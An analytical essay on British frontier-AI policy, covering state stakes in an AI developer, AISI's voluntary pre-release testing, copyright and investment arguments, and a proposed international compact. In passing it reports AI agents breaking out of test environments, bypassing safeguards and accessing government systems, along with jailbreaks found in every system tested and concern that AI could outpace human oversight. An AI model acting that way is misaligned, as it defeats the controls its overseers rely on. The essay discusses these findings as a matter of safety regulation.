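Through the Sovereign AI Unit, the government now invests in AI developers as well as hosting them, which creates a problem the theories above did not foresee. On 27 April 2026 it announced a stake in Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who formerly led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and Silver aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience instead of copying human writing. The company says its goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

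Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in what the British Business Bank called the largest European seed round in history (a seed round is a company's first major sale of shares). The government-owned bank invested $20 million, or 1.8% of the total. The Sovereign AI Unit also invested an undisclosed amount. It typically invests between £1 million and £10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. Even if the unit invested £10 million, public money would make up only about 3% of the round, and a smaller part of the company once the founders' shares are counted. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia also invested, so the British state now owns part of an AI company alongside the parent of one of the frontier developers it promised to regulate.

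The state's shareholdings are too small to give it much of a motive to avoid strict regulation, which may lower their value. If a new law cut Ineffable's value by a tenth, the bank would lose $2 million on paper, a negligible amount in a national budget. If the fund succeeds in creating a national champion, the stake could one day be worth far more, but by then the country would also have jobs and tax revenue at risk, which might matter more than the shares.

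The government's political stake is larger than its financial one. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the investment showed the government's determination that Britain should be "an AI maker", and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Silver had "the full support of the British state". After such statements, ministers would find it awkward if AISI judged Ineffable's system dangerous, or if a law they had drafted stopped its release. Sovereign AI (2026) also lists supercomputer access, visas and "the unique levers of the British state" among the support it offers start-ups, including Ineffable. The unit has secured a right of first refusal on future investments in several other companies that use public supercomputers, so the state may acquire interests in them too.

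State ownership need not lead to weaker rules. A government might set a legal threshold just above the size of its own company's models, or write duties that Ineffable could meet and its rivals could not. Foreign developers would then have grounds to complain of bias, and the public would still lack an impartial regulator. The state could also help with safety by using its stake to ask for information or insist on testing. Neither announcement mentions such conditions, and a minority investor in a $1.1 billion round could hardly dictate terms.

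A frontier law might not cover Ineffable at first. The company was still new in April, and a law based on a model's capabilities would apply only once it had built a sufficiently powerful model. Safeguards are easier to arrange at this early stage because nobody yet has a particular decision to defend.

The safeguards the government has described are weak. The British Business Bank invested through British Patient Capital, a legally separate commercial subsidiary, and stated that the deal implied no endorsement of Ineffable by the government or the bank. Using a subsidiary partly separates the people who manage those shares from the people who draft AI laws. The disclaimer is a weaker safeguard because the AI minister was offering the state's full support at the same time. The government's announcement describes no barrier between investor and regulator for the Sovereign AI Unit's own stake.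 It presents the fund as a venture capital investor "with the muscle of the state behind it" that cuts through red tape.

When the state bought the shares, the technology department was responsible for the investment fund, the promised frontier bill and AISI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that Narayan now holds the AI brief jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Promoting the industry and deciding how to regulate it therefore remain closely connected. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the June debate that a future government could repurpose or close AISI "overnight", and proposed making it an independent statutory body. He was worried about a change of policy like the one in Washington, but independence would also help AISI's staff to test a company in which their own ministers had invested.

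Britain has handled a much larger conflict of this kind before. After the state rescued several banks in 2008, the Treasury placed its shares in a separate company, UK Financial Investments, which managed them at arm's length while the Financial Services Authority continued to regulate the banks. A similar arrangement for AI would put the Sovereign AI Unit's shares under managers who take no part in AI regulation, and would give decisions about testing and enforcement to a body that ministers could not overrule to protect an investment. Tarassenko's proposal would partly achieve the second of these. Ministers would still write the law, so Parliament would need to know what the government owns. The government has declined to publish the size of its stake in Ineffable, saying the figure is commercially sensitive.

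## The government's case for testing by agreement and legislating later

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has given the fullest defence of testing by agreement. He took questions from the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), and from the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July, in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). In July he called the risks from frontier models "the single most important set of risks for our country". He did not tell either committee that a frontier law would scare investors away.

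He argued that AISI already gets what a law would be meant to secure, and that Britain has too little bargaining power to demand more. In September he added that copyright law made a frontier bill unnecessary. In November Burnham put an international agreement ahead of a domestic law.

### Existing law and early testing

Narayan told the human rights committee that laws on privacy, equality and many other subjects already apply to AI. Regulators mostly enforce them once a product is in use, while AISI tests models before release. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, pointed out that medicines, unlike AI, need approval before they can be sold. Narayan replied that AI was much more like the internet than like medicine. She said three regulators had told the committee that none of them could forbid a new AI product, and he did not dispute this.

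Within this system, ministers look for specific harms and legislate where they find a gap. The Online Safety Act covers social networks and search engines but might have missed chatbots that involve neither, so ministers sought powers in another bill to close that gap. They also decided that developers should face a distinct criminal liability over models that can create child sexual abuse material. The government therefore does not object in principle to putting legal duties on the companies that build models.

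In online safety, ministers had evidence of harm to act on. Narayan said he and the technology secretary had met bereaved families, and that the parents' testimony had pushed them to move fast. A frontier law would have to deal with disasters that have not happened yet. Waiting for people to report harm may be reasonable for chatbots, but it is a poor way to regulate a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. When Chi Onwurah asked whether the government had finished the review of gaps in AI regulation that MPs requested in 2023, Narayan said he had not seen a single review of that kind and could not say whether regulators outside his department had done their own.

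He also doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit a technology that changes so quickly. That is a good reason to keep technical tests out of an Act of Parliament, but an Act need not include them. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on Britain's approach to AI regulation, proposes a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. Parliament would set the aims, and the regulator could revise the detailed requirements as models changed.

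The government relies heavily on AISI for catastrophic risks. The government's case therefore depends on how much AISI can see and on what anyone can do about its findings.

### Access that no law requires

In July the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over their models. Narayan replied that legislation was secondary to the outcome, which was for Britain to be about the best place in the world for checking models before release. He said that, as far as he knew, no country, at least outside the United States, had early access to models because a statute required it. He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. (Closed models run on the developer's own systems, and nobody else can download them.)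 He credited this access to "state capacity", meaning skilled staff and good working relationships, and asked why Britain should switch to another method.

There is a sound argument for testing by agreement. A developer that works with AISI gets help from specialists in hacking and weapons, and it can fix a weakness before criminals find it. If testing were a legal duty, the same company might send its lawyers to the meetings and hand over only what the statute required. AISI would have a right to the model but might learn less about it. Officials also worry that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American tools, according to Constantin, who cites the Guardian.

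Narayan's facts give the argument only weak support, however. Few legislatures had tried to obtain access by statute, and the European Commission's power to demand access to general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act was not due to begin until August 2026, a month after he spoke. The lack of successful examples in July is therefore little evidence about whether such laws work. Britain's own access shows that companies will cooperate when they want to, but not what happens when they do not.

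A law need not replace cooperation either. Bank supervisors routinely talk informally to banks, and the banks answer partly because the supervisor could insist. Parliament could leave AISI's joint research as it is and give another body the right to demand a model when a developer refuses. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that such a law could largely be based on principles that most frontier developers accepted at the Seoul summit, including mandatory testing before release. Narayan did not rule out a statute "at some point". In February he had seen no reason to think that changing AISI's design would improve its access, though he promised to keep the question under review.

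### What AISI has been able to test

AISI's access to models was poor at first. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that governments should help test their next models, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not given AISI access before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Access then improved, and AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. In July 2026 Narayan said that AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" that the three companies had recently produced.

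AISI's testers have found serious weaknesses. Onwurah reminded Narayan in February that AISI's December 2025 report described successful "jailbreaks" of every system it had tested. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or disguising a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. AISI also found that some safeguards were improving quickly. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to break one model as another released six months earlier. Ministers can fairly cite that as a sign that companies respond to testing, but no company had to delay a release because of AISI's findings.

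Maynard raised two more recent cases. He said AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models. He said its work appeared in their safety cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's risks and tests, and offered the committee more detail.

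Both men could be right, because AISI can test a model thoroughly and still not know whether the version on sale is safe. Developers keep changing the safeguards until release. Suppose testers find a way round a filter that blocks advice on hacking, and the developer repairs it the day before launch. Unless the testers can try again, they know only that the old filter failed. A test that finds nothing in a few days may also be falsely reassuring, because some dangerous abilities appear only after testers have spent weeks giving a model better tools and instructions.

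The number of models AISI has tested is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the tests provide. Even if companies never refused access, a statute could help by guaranteeing testers a minimum period and requiring developers to show them the final safeguards. Testers now have to negotiate for both.

Two months after Narayan spoke, the agreement failed more obviously. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not test new models from either company. This would be the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

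The effect of a British market rule would have depended on who made that decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1. But Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, reported that officials suspected AISI's access now depended on the American government as well. If Anthropic alone chose not to take part, the rule could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain. If the American government was restricting access, the company would have faced conflicting demands from the two governments, and British customers might have had to wait for the model or go without it.

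Dacombe is not enthusiastic about bans, and she thinks Britain should make more of its soft power. Yet she described AISI's earlier access as "a system of patronage" that relied on the companies' good grace. Narayan had made a similar point in July, when he called Britain's ability to examine models "very tenuous". He had also asked that any change of method be judged by its effect on the outcome. On that test, his argument had become much weaker by the end of September. Ministers can no longer argue that goodwill reliably secures access, though they can still argue that a law might make it worse.

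AISI still tests some American models. Constantin reported in December that two OpenAI tools had broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. That finding is useful to the people who defend British networks whether it comes before or after a model's release, but it does not show that early access has returned, because AISI can also test models already on sale.

### Knowing about a danger and stopping it

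Maynard also suggested to Narayan that Britain could not stop the release of a dangerous model. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan agreed, adding that Britain could not stop very capable Chinese models either. Many of those are open-weight. He concluded that Britain should prepare to withstand the risks instead of hoping to contain them. AISI shares its findings with the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can then help protect power stations, hospitals and banks.

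He has a point that if a model makes hacking much easier, blocking it in Britain would not stop criminals from using it abroad. Preparing British networks for attacks would do more good, and a minister would be foolish to neglect that work to pass a law.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from a model in use inside Britain. If a bank's AI system began to behave dangerously, an order to stop the service could prevent harm even if the same model kept running in other countries. The spread of Chinese models is also no argument against duties that do not involve stopping a model, such as incident reporting. A British authority could learn from an OpenAI incident report even if a Chinese company did not file one. Narayan was answering the claim that Britain should be able to halt a release, and his answer does not address the other nine gaps that Liam Byrne's committee listed four months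 later.

### Building leverage before writing rules

Narayan gave a second reason for caution in July. He said "we did not have any of these companies here", blamed this on 15 years of failure by the British state and its technology sector, and admitted that it limited what the government could do. His remedy was to build what he calls sovereignty, which he defined in February as enough "strategic leverage" to guarantee access to the essential ingredients of AI and to meet Britain's economic and security aims. In July he added the power to shape the technology according to British values.

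He described the route to sovereignty as a ladder with three steps:

1. **Secure enough.** Britain first has to obtain the things it needs but cannot make. Narayan said he had negotiated for 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, and called this the largest deployment in Europe.
2. **Diversify.** It should then buy from several suppliers so that none can dictate terms. He had approached the chip companies Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova as well as British firms.
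3. **Build British.** Finally, it should make some products itself. He named chips for inference, the work of running a model after its training, along with AI for drug discovery, new materials and driverless vehicles. The government has promised to buy new British chips as start-ups overcome technical hurdles, which should help them to raise private money.

Jonathan Reynolds made a related point in December, when he said that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Britain does have someone to regulate, because its law could reach some of the people who build a frontier model and every company that sells one in the country. It has plenty of customers for these models, and Narayan boasted in February that many of the teams behind Google's Gemini models work at DeepMind in London's King's Cross. That is hard to reconcile with his remark in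 July that none of the leading developers was in Britain, in the sense of being incorporated or training models there.

It is also unclear how climbing the ladder would give Britain power over frontier developers. Buying chips lets British companies and public services run AI, but it makes Britain more dependent on the countries that supply them. Narayan told MPs that chips account for 70% to 75% of a data centre's value. If that share applied to the £28.2 billion of investment that the government credits to its five AI Growth Zones, roughly £20 billion would go on chips, most of them foreign. Buying from several suppliers would help Britain bargain over price, but Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova are all American, so a US government decision could affect all three.

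Building British products offers more, because a country that makes something others cannot do without has leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced computer chips, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. But it did so largely under American pressure, which suggests that a bigger power may end up using a smaller country's leverage. Narayan's best British example, the chip designer Arm, has its headquarters in Cambridge, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it.

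Britain also needs leverage that applies to the testing of frontier models. Narayan said the government was not trying to spend large sums of public money on a frontier language model, and that Britain would concentrate on other kinds of AI. That is probably a sensible use of a limited budget, but success in drug discovery would not oblige OpenAI to show AISI a new chatbot. Britain would have to threaten to withhold its drug discovery product to gain access to the chatbot, and the threat would hurt the British company that made the product.

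Whether becoming a maker would make regulation easier depends on what Britain made. A supplier that frontier developers could not replace would give ministers something to bargain with. More laboratories would put more people and property within a regulator's reach, but would also give ministers more jobs to protect. The negotiations over the ozone layer are a discouraging precedent. In the 1980s Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries was a major producer of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the layer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* that Britain was among the countries that most resisted strict limits. Being a maker gave Britain influence over the treaty, which it used to protect its industry.

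The most important decisions about frontier models might come before Britain has the leverage it is waiting for. Narayan hoped that Britain would have far more leverage within five years, and that in three to five years it would no longer be building data centres with foreign chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) listed some obstacles in July, including industrial electricity at three times American prices and the concentration of 80% of working data centre capacity in London. Matt Clifford expected AI to be a dominant force in the economy and national security by 2029, and Burnham thinks a tipping point is already close. Narayan has also not said how much leverage would be enough, and the ladder has no step at which Britain would legislate.

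### Whether copyright law already does the job

At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. According to Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, he argued that Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture" (the design behind most leading language models). He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

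Training a language model involves copying enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In Britain a commercial developer generally needs the owners' permission to make those copies, so the obstacle Narayan described is real. But John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. Licences for a very large collection are expensive and hard to arrange, and Buyers thought Narayan had this practical difficulty in mind.

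Copying without a licence does not usually lead to a ban either. Buyers explained that such infringement is unlikely to be a crime, and that the material's owners normally sue to enforce their rights. A developer might lose and have to pay, or settle and carry on, but no public authority would examine whether the model was dangerous.

The courts have not settled the question either. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing told Breese that he knew of no leading British case on training AI with copyright material, and that the closest was *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, originally alleged that Stability had copied its images to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and had dropped that claim, along with its complaints about the images the model produced. The High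 Court rejected a remaining claim of secondary copyright infringement because the model did not store copies of Getty's pictures.

The case exposes the main flaw in Narayan's argument. British copyright law restricts only copying that takes place in Britain, so it did not catch a company that had trained its model elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic can train in the United States and sell the finished models to British users, and Narayan told MPs he could not stop the release of those models.

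Copyright law protects authors and artists, and it has nothing to do with whether a model is safe. A company could pay for every book in its training data and still produce a system that helps people write computer viruses. The law may also have little effect on Ineffable Intelligence, whose planned system would learn from its own experience instead of human writing. The government owns part of this company, which is trying to build superintelligence, even though a minister has said that Britain effectively bans it.

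The claim about electricity and data centres is no stronger, because the government is using AI Growth Zones to remove that obstacle. Narayan put Britain's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. Breese noted that his own department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and that forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3, roughly two to four times as much. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, but if a shortage of it protects Britain, adding capacity reduces that protection.

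Buyers said that Britain had some laws for particular industries and very general emergency powers, but "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". Copyright may have complicated the politics of an AI bill, but copyright law is not a substitute for one.

### An international agreement first

Besides the copyright claim, Burnham's case for waiting draws on a letter of 29 November 2026 from AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors told Burnham that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and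 control them (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The people in charge of Britain's alternative to regulation also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is awkward for the policy of relying on tests, because testing alone cannot solve that problem. AISI can warn a developer about a weakness the developer knows how to fix. But if nobody knows how to make a more powerful system safe, the useful responses are to delay it, restrict its use or stop building it, and AISI cannot order any of these.

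Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and answered it with the Manchester Compact. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. The Prime Minister's Office said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and would offer its expertise to other countries. The government has budgeted a further £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyber attacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

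Putting the Compact's four guardrails into practice would take more than Britain has now.

| Guardrail | What would make it effective | What Britain has now |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Safety techniques that work on more powerful systems, and a way to halt work without them | Research at AISI, but no power to halt a developer's work |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | A duty to report, with penalties for concealment | A request to companies |
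| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A right to examine models, including their final safeguards | Testing by agreement |
| AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Many separate rules on how people use AI | Existing laws, which vary by sector |

A developer might skip the British market over a testing duty, as Reynolds fears, but it could hardly skip every G20 country if they all imposed one. Together they produce about 85% of the world's economic output. A common rule would also stop countries undercutting one another to win investment. A minister could therefore support a testing duty in a treaty but oppose the same duty in a purely British law.

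But G20 leaders issue declarations that are not legally binding, so even a successful Compact would bind companies only after individual countries had legislated. Britain would still need a frontier bill. G20 leaders also act by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken or block the text. A smaller group of large markets would be easier to assemble and might be enough to deter developers from withholding their models.

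Britain has shown that a country can have influence without a law of its own. At Bletchley in 2023, it persuaded governments including the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks. Seven more AI safety institutes appeared in the two years after Britain founded the first, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Britain also supplied the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

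In each case, though, Britain was asking others for something it already did or was willing to do itself. Other governments copied an institute that Britain was already running. Persuading them to impose binding duties is harder while British ministers argue against one of those duties at home. Reynolds rejected compulsory testing six days after Burnham called for independent checks on developers. A foreign negotiator could reasonably ask whether Britain wants the Compact to make such testing compulsory and, if so, why it opposes the idea at home.

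Britain's handling of an existing agreement will not reassure that negotiator. In 2024 Britain signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which commits countries to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, pointed out to Narayan in February that neither Britain nor any other signatory had ratified it. Narayan saw no significant obstacle but said the necessary work was extensive. If the Manchester Compact moved at the same pace, its promises would have no legal force in Britain until 2029 or later.

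Countries that regulate first often negotiate better. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, nine years before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. The ban gave American manufacturers a reason to want limits on their foreign competitors, and American diplomats could ask other countries to follow their example. Britain would probably have less influence than this comparison suggests, because the United States also had an enormous market. Still, a modest British law on incident reporting would give Burnham a working model to show other leaders, as AISI did for testing.

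Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. He has an option between acting alone and doing nothing until then. Acts of Parliament often contain provisions that take effect only when a minister orders it, so Parliament could impose a reporting duty at once and delay compulsory testing until enough other countries had agreed to require it. Developers would know what was coming, and British negotiators could show that the country was ready to carry out its part of an agreement.

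## The view that rules would help Britain attract investment

Some supporters of a frontier AI law argue that it would not reduce investment in Britain. They think businesses would use AI more if they trusted it, investors would prefer a law already settled to one still promised, and British firms could sell safety testing abroad. *Guardrails for growth*, the report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes this case most fully.

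### Trust and the use of AI

The committee began its inquiry on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to this evidence, as the committee announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In its report five weeks later, the committee argued that Britain would gain most from AI if its use spread throughout the economy, and that this would not happen without trust. It wrote that AI agents had recently damaged that trust by breaking out of test environments, bypassing safeguards and accessing government systems.

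On this view, the committee's ten gaps are commercial problems as well as safety problems. A hospital that buys an AI system cannot examine the underlying model, so it relies on the developer's claims. It would know more if independent experts had checked those claims and developers had to report serious failures. It is harder to argue that a power to halt a model would help customers. Such a power might reassure patients, but a hospital that had built its appointments system on the model could suddenly lose that system.

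The committee recommended five approaches and thought none would be enough alone:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

It called for a government strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. It also aimed to protect AISI's voluntary work with developers, so it did not propose replacing cooperation with legal powers.

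The committee's report calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It started from OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. The £400 billion figure uses the top of that range, and the same calculation at the bottom gives about £120 billion. Neither figure measures how much of the gain depends on a law.

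A frontier law would not address some of the causes of this hesitation. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the technology department, DSIT, surveyed 1,347 business leaders and found that only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. In the same research, members of the public said they judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. A statutory safety mark might win their trust, but a well-known voluntary one might too.

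Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Business and Trade Committee in April 2026 that growth would come from British businesses "adopting, assimilating and innovating", and that the government overestimated what big American companies could do for the economy. He described a project in which two universities helped planning officers in South Cambridgeshire build their own AI tools for about £20,000. Four months later he heard announcements that Google would solve planning across the country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* similarly argues that the people who use AI will probably capture most of its value, because competition between developers should keep prices down.

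If that is right, a new law could drive a laboratory out of Britain and the country could still be better off, as long as companies kept selling their models here. This is a good reason not to treat investment by frontier developers as the main goal. But a country that prospers by using other people's models well is still an AI taker, so accepting this argument would come close to abandoning Matt Clifford's ambition.

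### Planning around a known rule

Lord Holmes has made the broadest claim about investors. "Right-size regulation", he told the conference that Hogg reported, is good for innovators, investors, citizens and consumers. In the June 2026 debate, he said that everyone needs "clarity, consistency and coherence" (Hansard, 2026). His claim about right-size regulation is true by definition until he specifies a duty, because regulation that drove investors away would not be the right size. His telecoms example is also a poor match for frontier AI. In the 1980s the regulator made British Telecom, the former monopoly, connect its competitors' calls, which gave new companies a reason to invest. A duty to test frontier models would open a market in this way only for companies that do the testing.

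The argument from certainty is more precise. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that when a company cannot recover the money it spends on a project, it can be better off waiting for more information, even if the project looks profitable today.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs £100 million and will return £130 million if the government passes a light rule or £80 million if it passes a heavy one. If the company thinks the two are equally likely, investing now brings an average gain of £5 million. Waiting for the decision and building only under the light rule brings an average gain of £15 million, less whatever the delay costs. The company will probably wait, and Britain will get no investment from the project in the meantime. If Parliament instead settled on a moderate rule that left a return of £110 million, the company would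 gain £10 million by building at once and would have no reason to wait.

In the same example, the company would also have certainty if Parliament passed the heavy rule, but it would be certain of losing £20 million and would go elsewhere. A believable promise of the light rule, or of no rule, would attract it more than the moderate one. Jonathan Reynolds offers developers a kind of certainty when he says that testing should not become a legal duty. But a statute lasts longer than a minister's opinion, which may not survive a reshuffle or a serious accident.

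There is little sign that uncertainty kept large investors out of Britain. Before the Action Plan, companies announced £25 billion of data centre spending while the government was promising a law whose contents nobody knew. But announcements commit a company to little, and a frontier law would hardly affect the owner of a data centre, so the figure is weaker evidence about laboratories. The better evidence of harm comes from companies that buy checks on AI systems. DSIT reported uncertainty about how British rules would apply in future and how they would fit with the EU's AI Act. Some British buyers looked to that Act, and to a New York law on bias audits, when choosing what to buy.

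The committee's own package would provide little certainty at first. Companies can easily plan for a duty to report incidents within a fixed number of days, but a general duty to prevent harm is hard to plan for because nobody knows what it requires until a regulator has issued guidance and courts have decided cases. British employers have had a similar duty since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and they can now draw on fifty years of guidance and rulings. The committee also wants more flexible regulation. A regulator that can revise its requirements quickly will keep up with the technology, but investors will find those requirements harder to predict.

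### The Tony Blair Institute's narrow law

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, tried to design a law that developers could accept. It worked with academics on *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published in September 2024, when ministers were drafting a bill. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were among the contributors, though they did not necessarily endorse every point.

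The paper proposed that a first bill should bind only well-resourced developers of highly capable models and exempt smaller ones. The proposal started from the promises 16 companies made at the Seoul summit to assess risks throughout a model's life, define which risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below those limits, and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them. Parliament would leave technical details, such as which models counted, to expert bodies that could update them.

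AISI would become an independent body established by law, but not a regulator. It would set standards and report publicly on whether companies complied, while existing regulators enforced the rules. Ministers might have the power to impose penalties until a suitable regulator was ready.

Two of the proposals were meant to help developers. Britain would accept safety tests from other countries that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, so a company would not have to repeat them or show its secrets to several governments. The government would also publish a timetable for any later bill. The paper suggested introducing the first bill in early 2025, after the American election and before the EU finished its code of practice for general-purpose models, but ministers missed that date.

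The possible penalties included losing access to British resources, such as government contracts or the health data in UK Biobank. Britain could then use what it offers developers to enforce its rules, without having to take action in California. The penalty would also hurt British patients and public services that might have benefited from the company's work.

The paper supports the investment argument less than its title suggests. It warned that a rushed bill could make Britain less attractive for AI research, and that merely delaying a model's release in Britain would do little for safety. It also cited the lack of similar American rules as a reason to concentrate on how people use AI for now. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that Britain can set a high bar "without driving innovation offshore" by building on what companies already do, but it also warns that new demands could lead companies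 to leave such a small market.

Both proposals are therefore designed to avoid driving developers away rather than to attract them. The closer a law stays to existing practice, the less it costs companies, but the less it changes. The main benefit of such a law would be to stop companies from dropping promises that became inconvenient.

### Selling safety testing abroad

AI assurance means checking whether an AI system works safely and as its maker claims. An assurance firm might audit recruitment software for bias or test whether outsiders can make a bank's chatbot reveal customers' details. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain "could lead in the AI assurance industry". In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee cited her evidence when it said that exporting assurance could bring Britain growth and influence over AI.

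Britain has a promising start in AI assurance. In 2024 DSIT counted 524 firms supplying it. They employed about 12,600 people and added roughly £1 billion to the economy, a bigger share of the economy than in the United States, Germany or France. Only 84 firms specialised in assurance, and they contributed £360 million of that £1 billion.

Forecasts for the size of Britain's AI assurance market in 2035 differ widely. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* put it at £6.53 billion if it kept growing at its recent pace. A year later, the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) put it at over £18.8 billion if Britain removed the barriers to wider use of AI. The lower figure requires growth of about 18.5% a year for 11 years, and the higher one about 30%.

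Neither forecast depends on a frontier law. Frontier Economics expected the market to reach the lower figure even if many of its current problems persisted. The government's roadmap relies on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assurers need and an £11 million innovation fund. A year later, a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, was working on the plan, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). Some customers already have strong reasons of their own to pay for assurance. Those given in techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* include the danger of serious errors and the need to check suppliers' claims.

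The history of accountancy suggests that an assurance industry can expand abroad even when the law at home does not generally require companies to use it. In 1856 Parliament dropped its general requirement for registered companies to have their accounts audited, and did not restore it until 1900. British accountants opened offices in New York in the 1880s and 1890s to look after British investors' money.

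A statute could still secure access to information where goodwill may not. Assurance firms told the government that they struggled to get the information they needed, often because clients wanted to protect commercial secrets. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission is badly placed to object, but a law could give approved testers a right to see and publish certain facts.

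The other problem is that companies buy too little testing, because the developer pays for a safety test but much of the benefit goes to people who never buy its product. Economists call this a positive externality, and Frontier Economics named it as one of four barriers in the market. The government could make testing compulsory or subsidise it, and the consultancy's own list of policies included incentives, accreditation and research funding.

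A frontier law would also create very few customers. If ten developers each spent £20 million a year with British testers (an invented and generous figure), the total would be £200 million, or about 1% of the government's forecast for 2035. Most of the market lies in checking how banks, drug companies and other organisations use AI. Foreign customers will mainly want proof that they comply with their own countries' laws, so a British certificate is worth buying only if those countries recognise it. The quality of assurance also needs to improve. DSIT found that no accredited British body yet issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, and cited research suggesting that 38% of tools for governing AI may use measurements that could cause harm.

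### Embryo research after the Warnock report

During the June debate Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked the government to set up a commission on AI like the Warnock committee of the 1980s. That precedent appeals to supporters of an AI law because Britain regulated embryo research strictly and remained a leader in it.

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Oldham in 1978. Four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into the new science. In 1984 her committee recommended that a public authority should license research on human embryos and that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament wrote both recommendations into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

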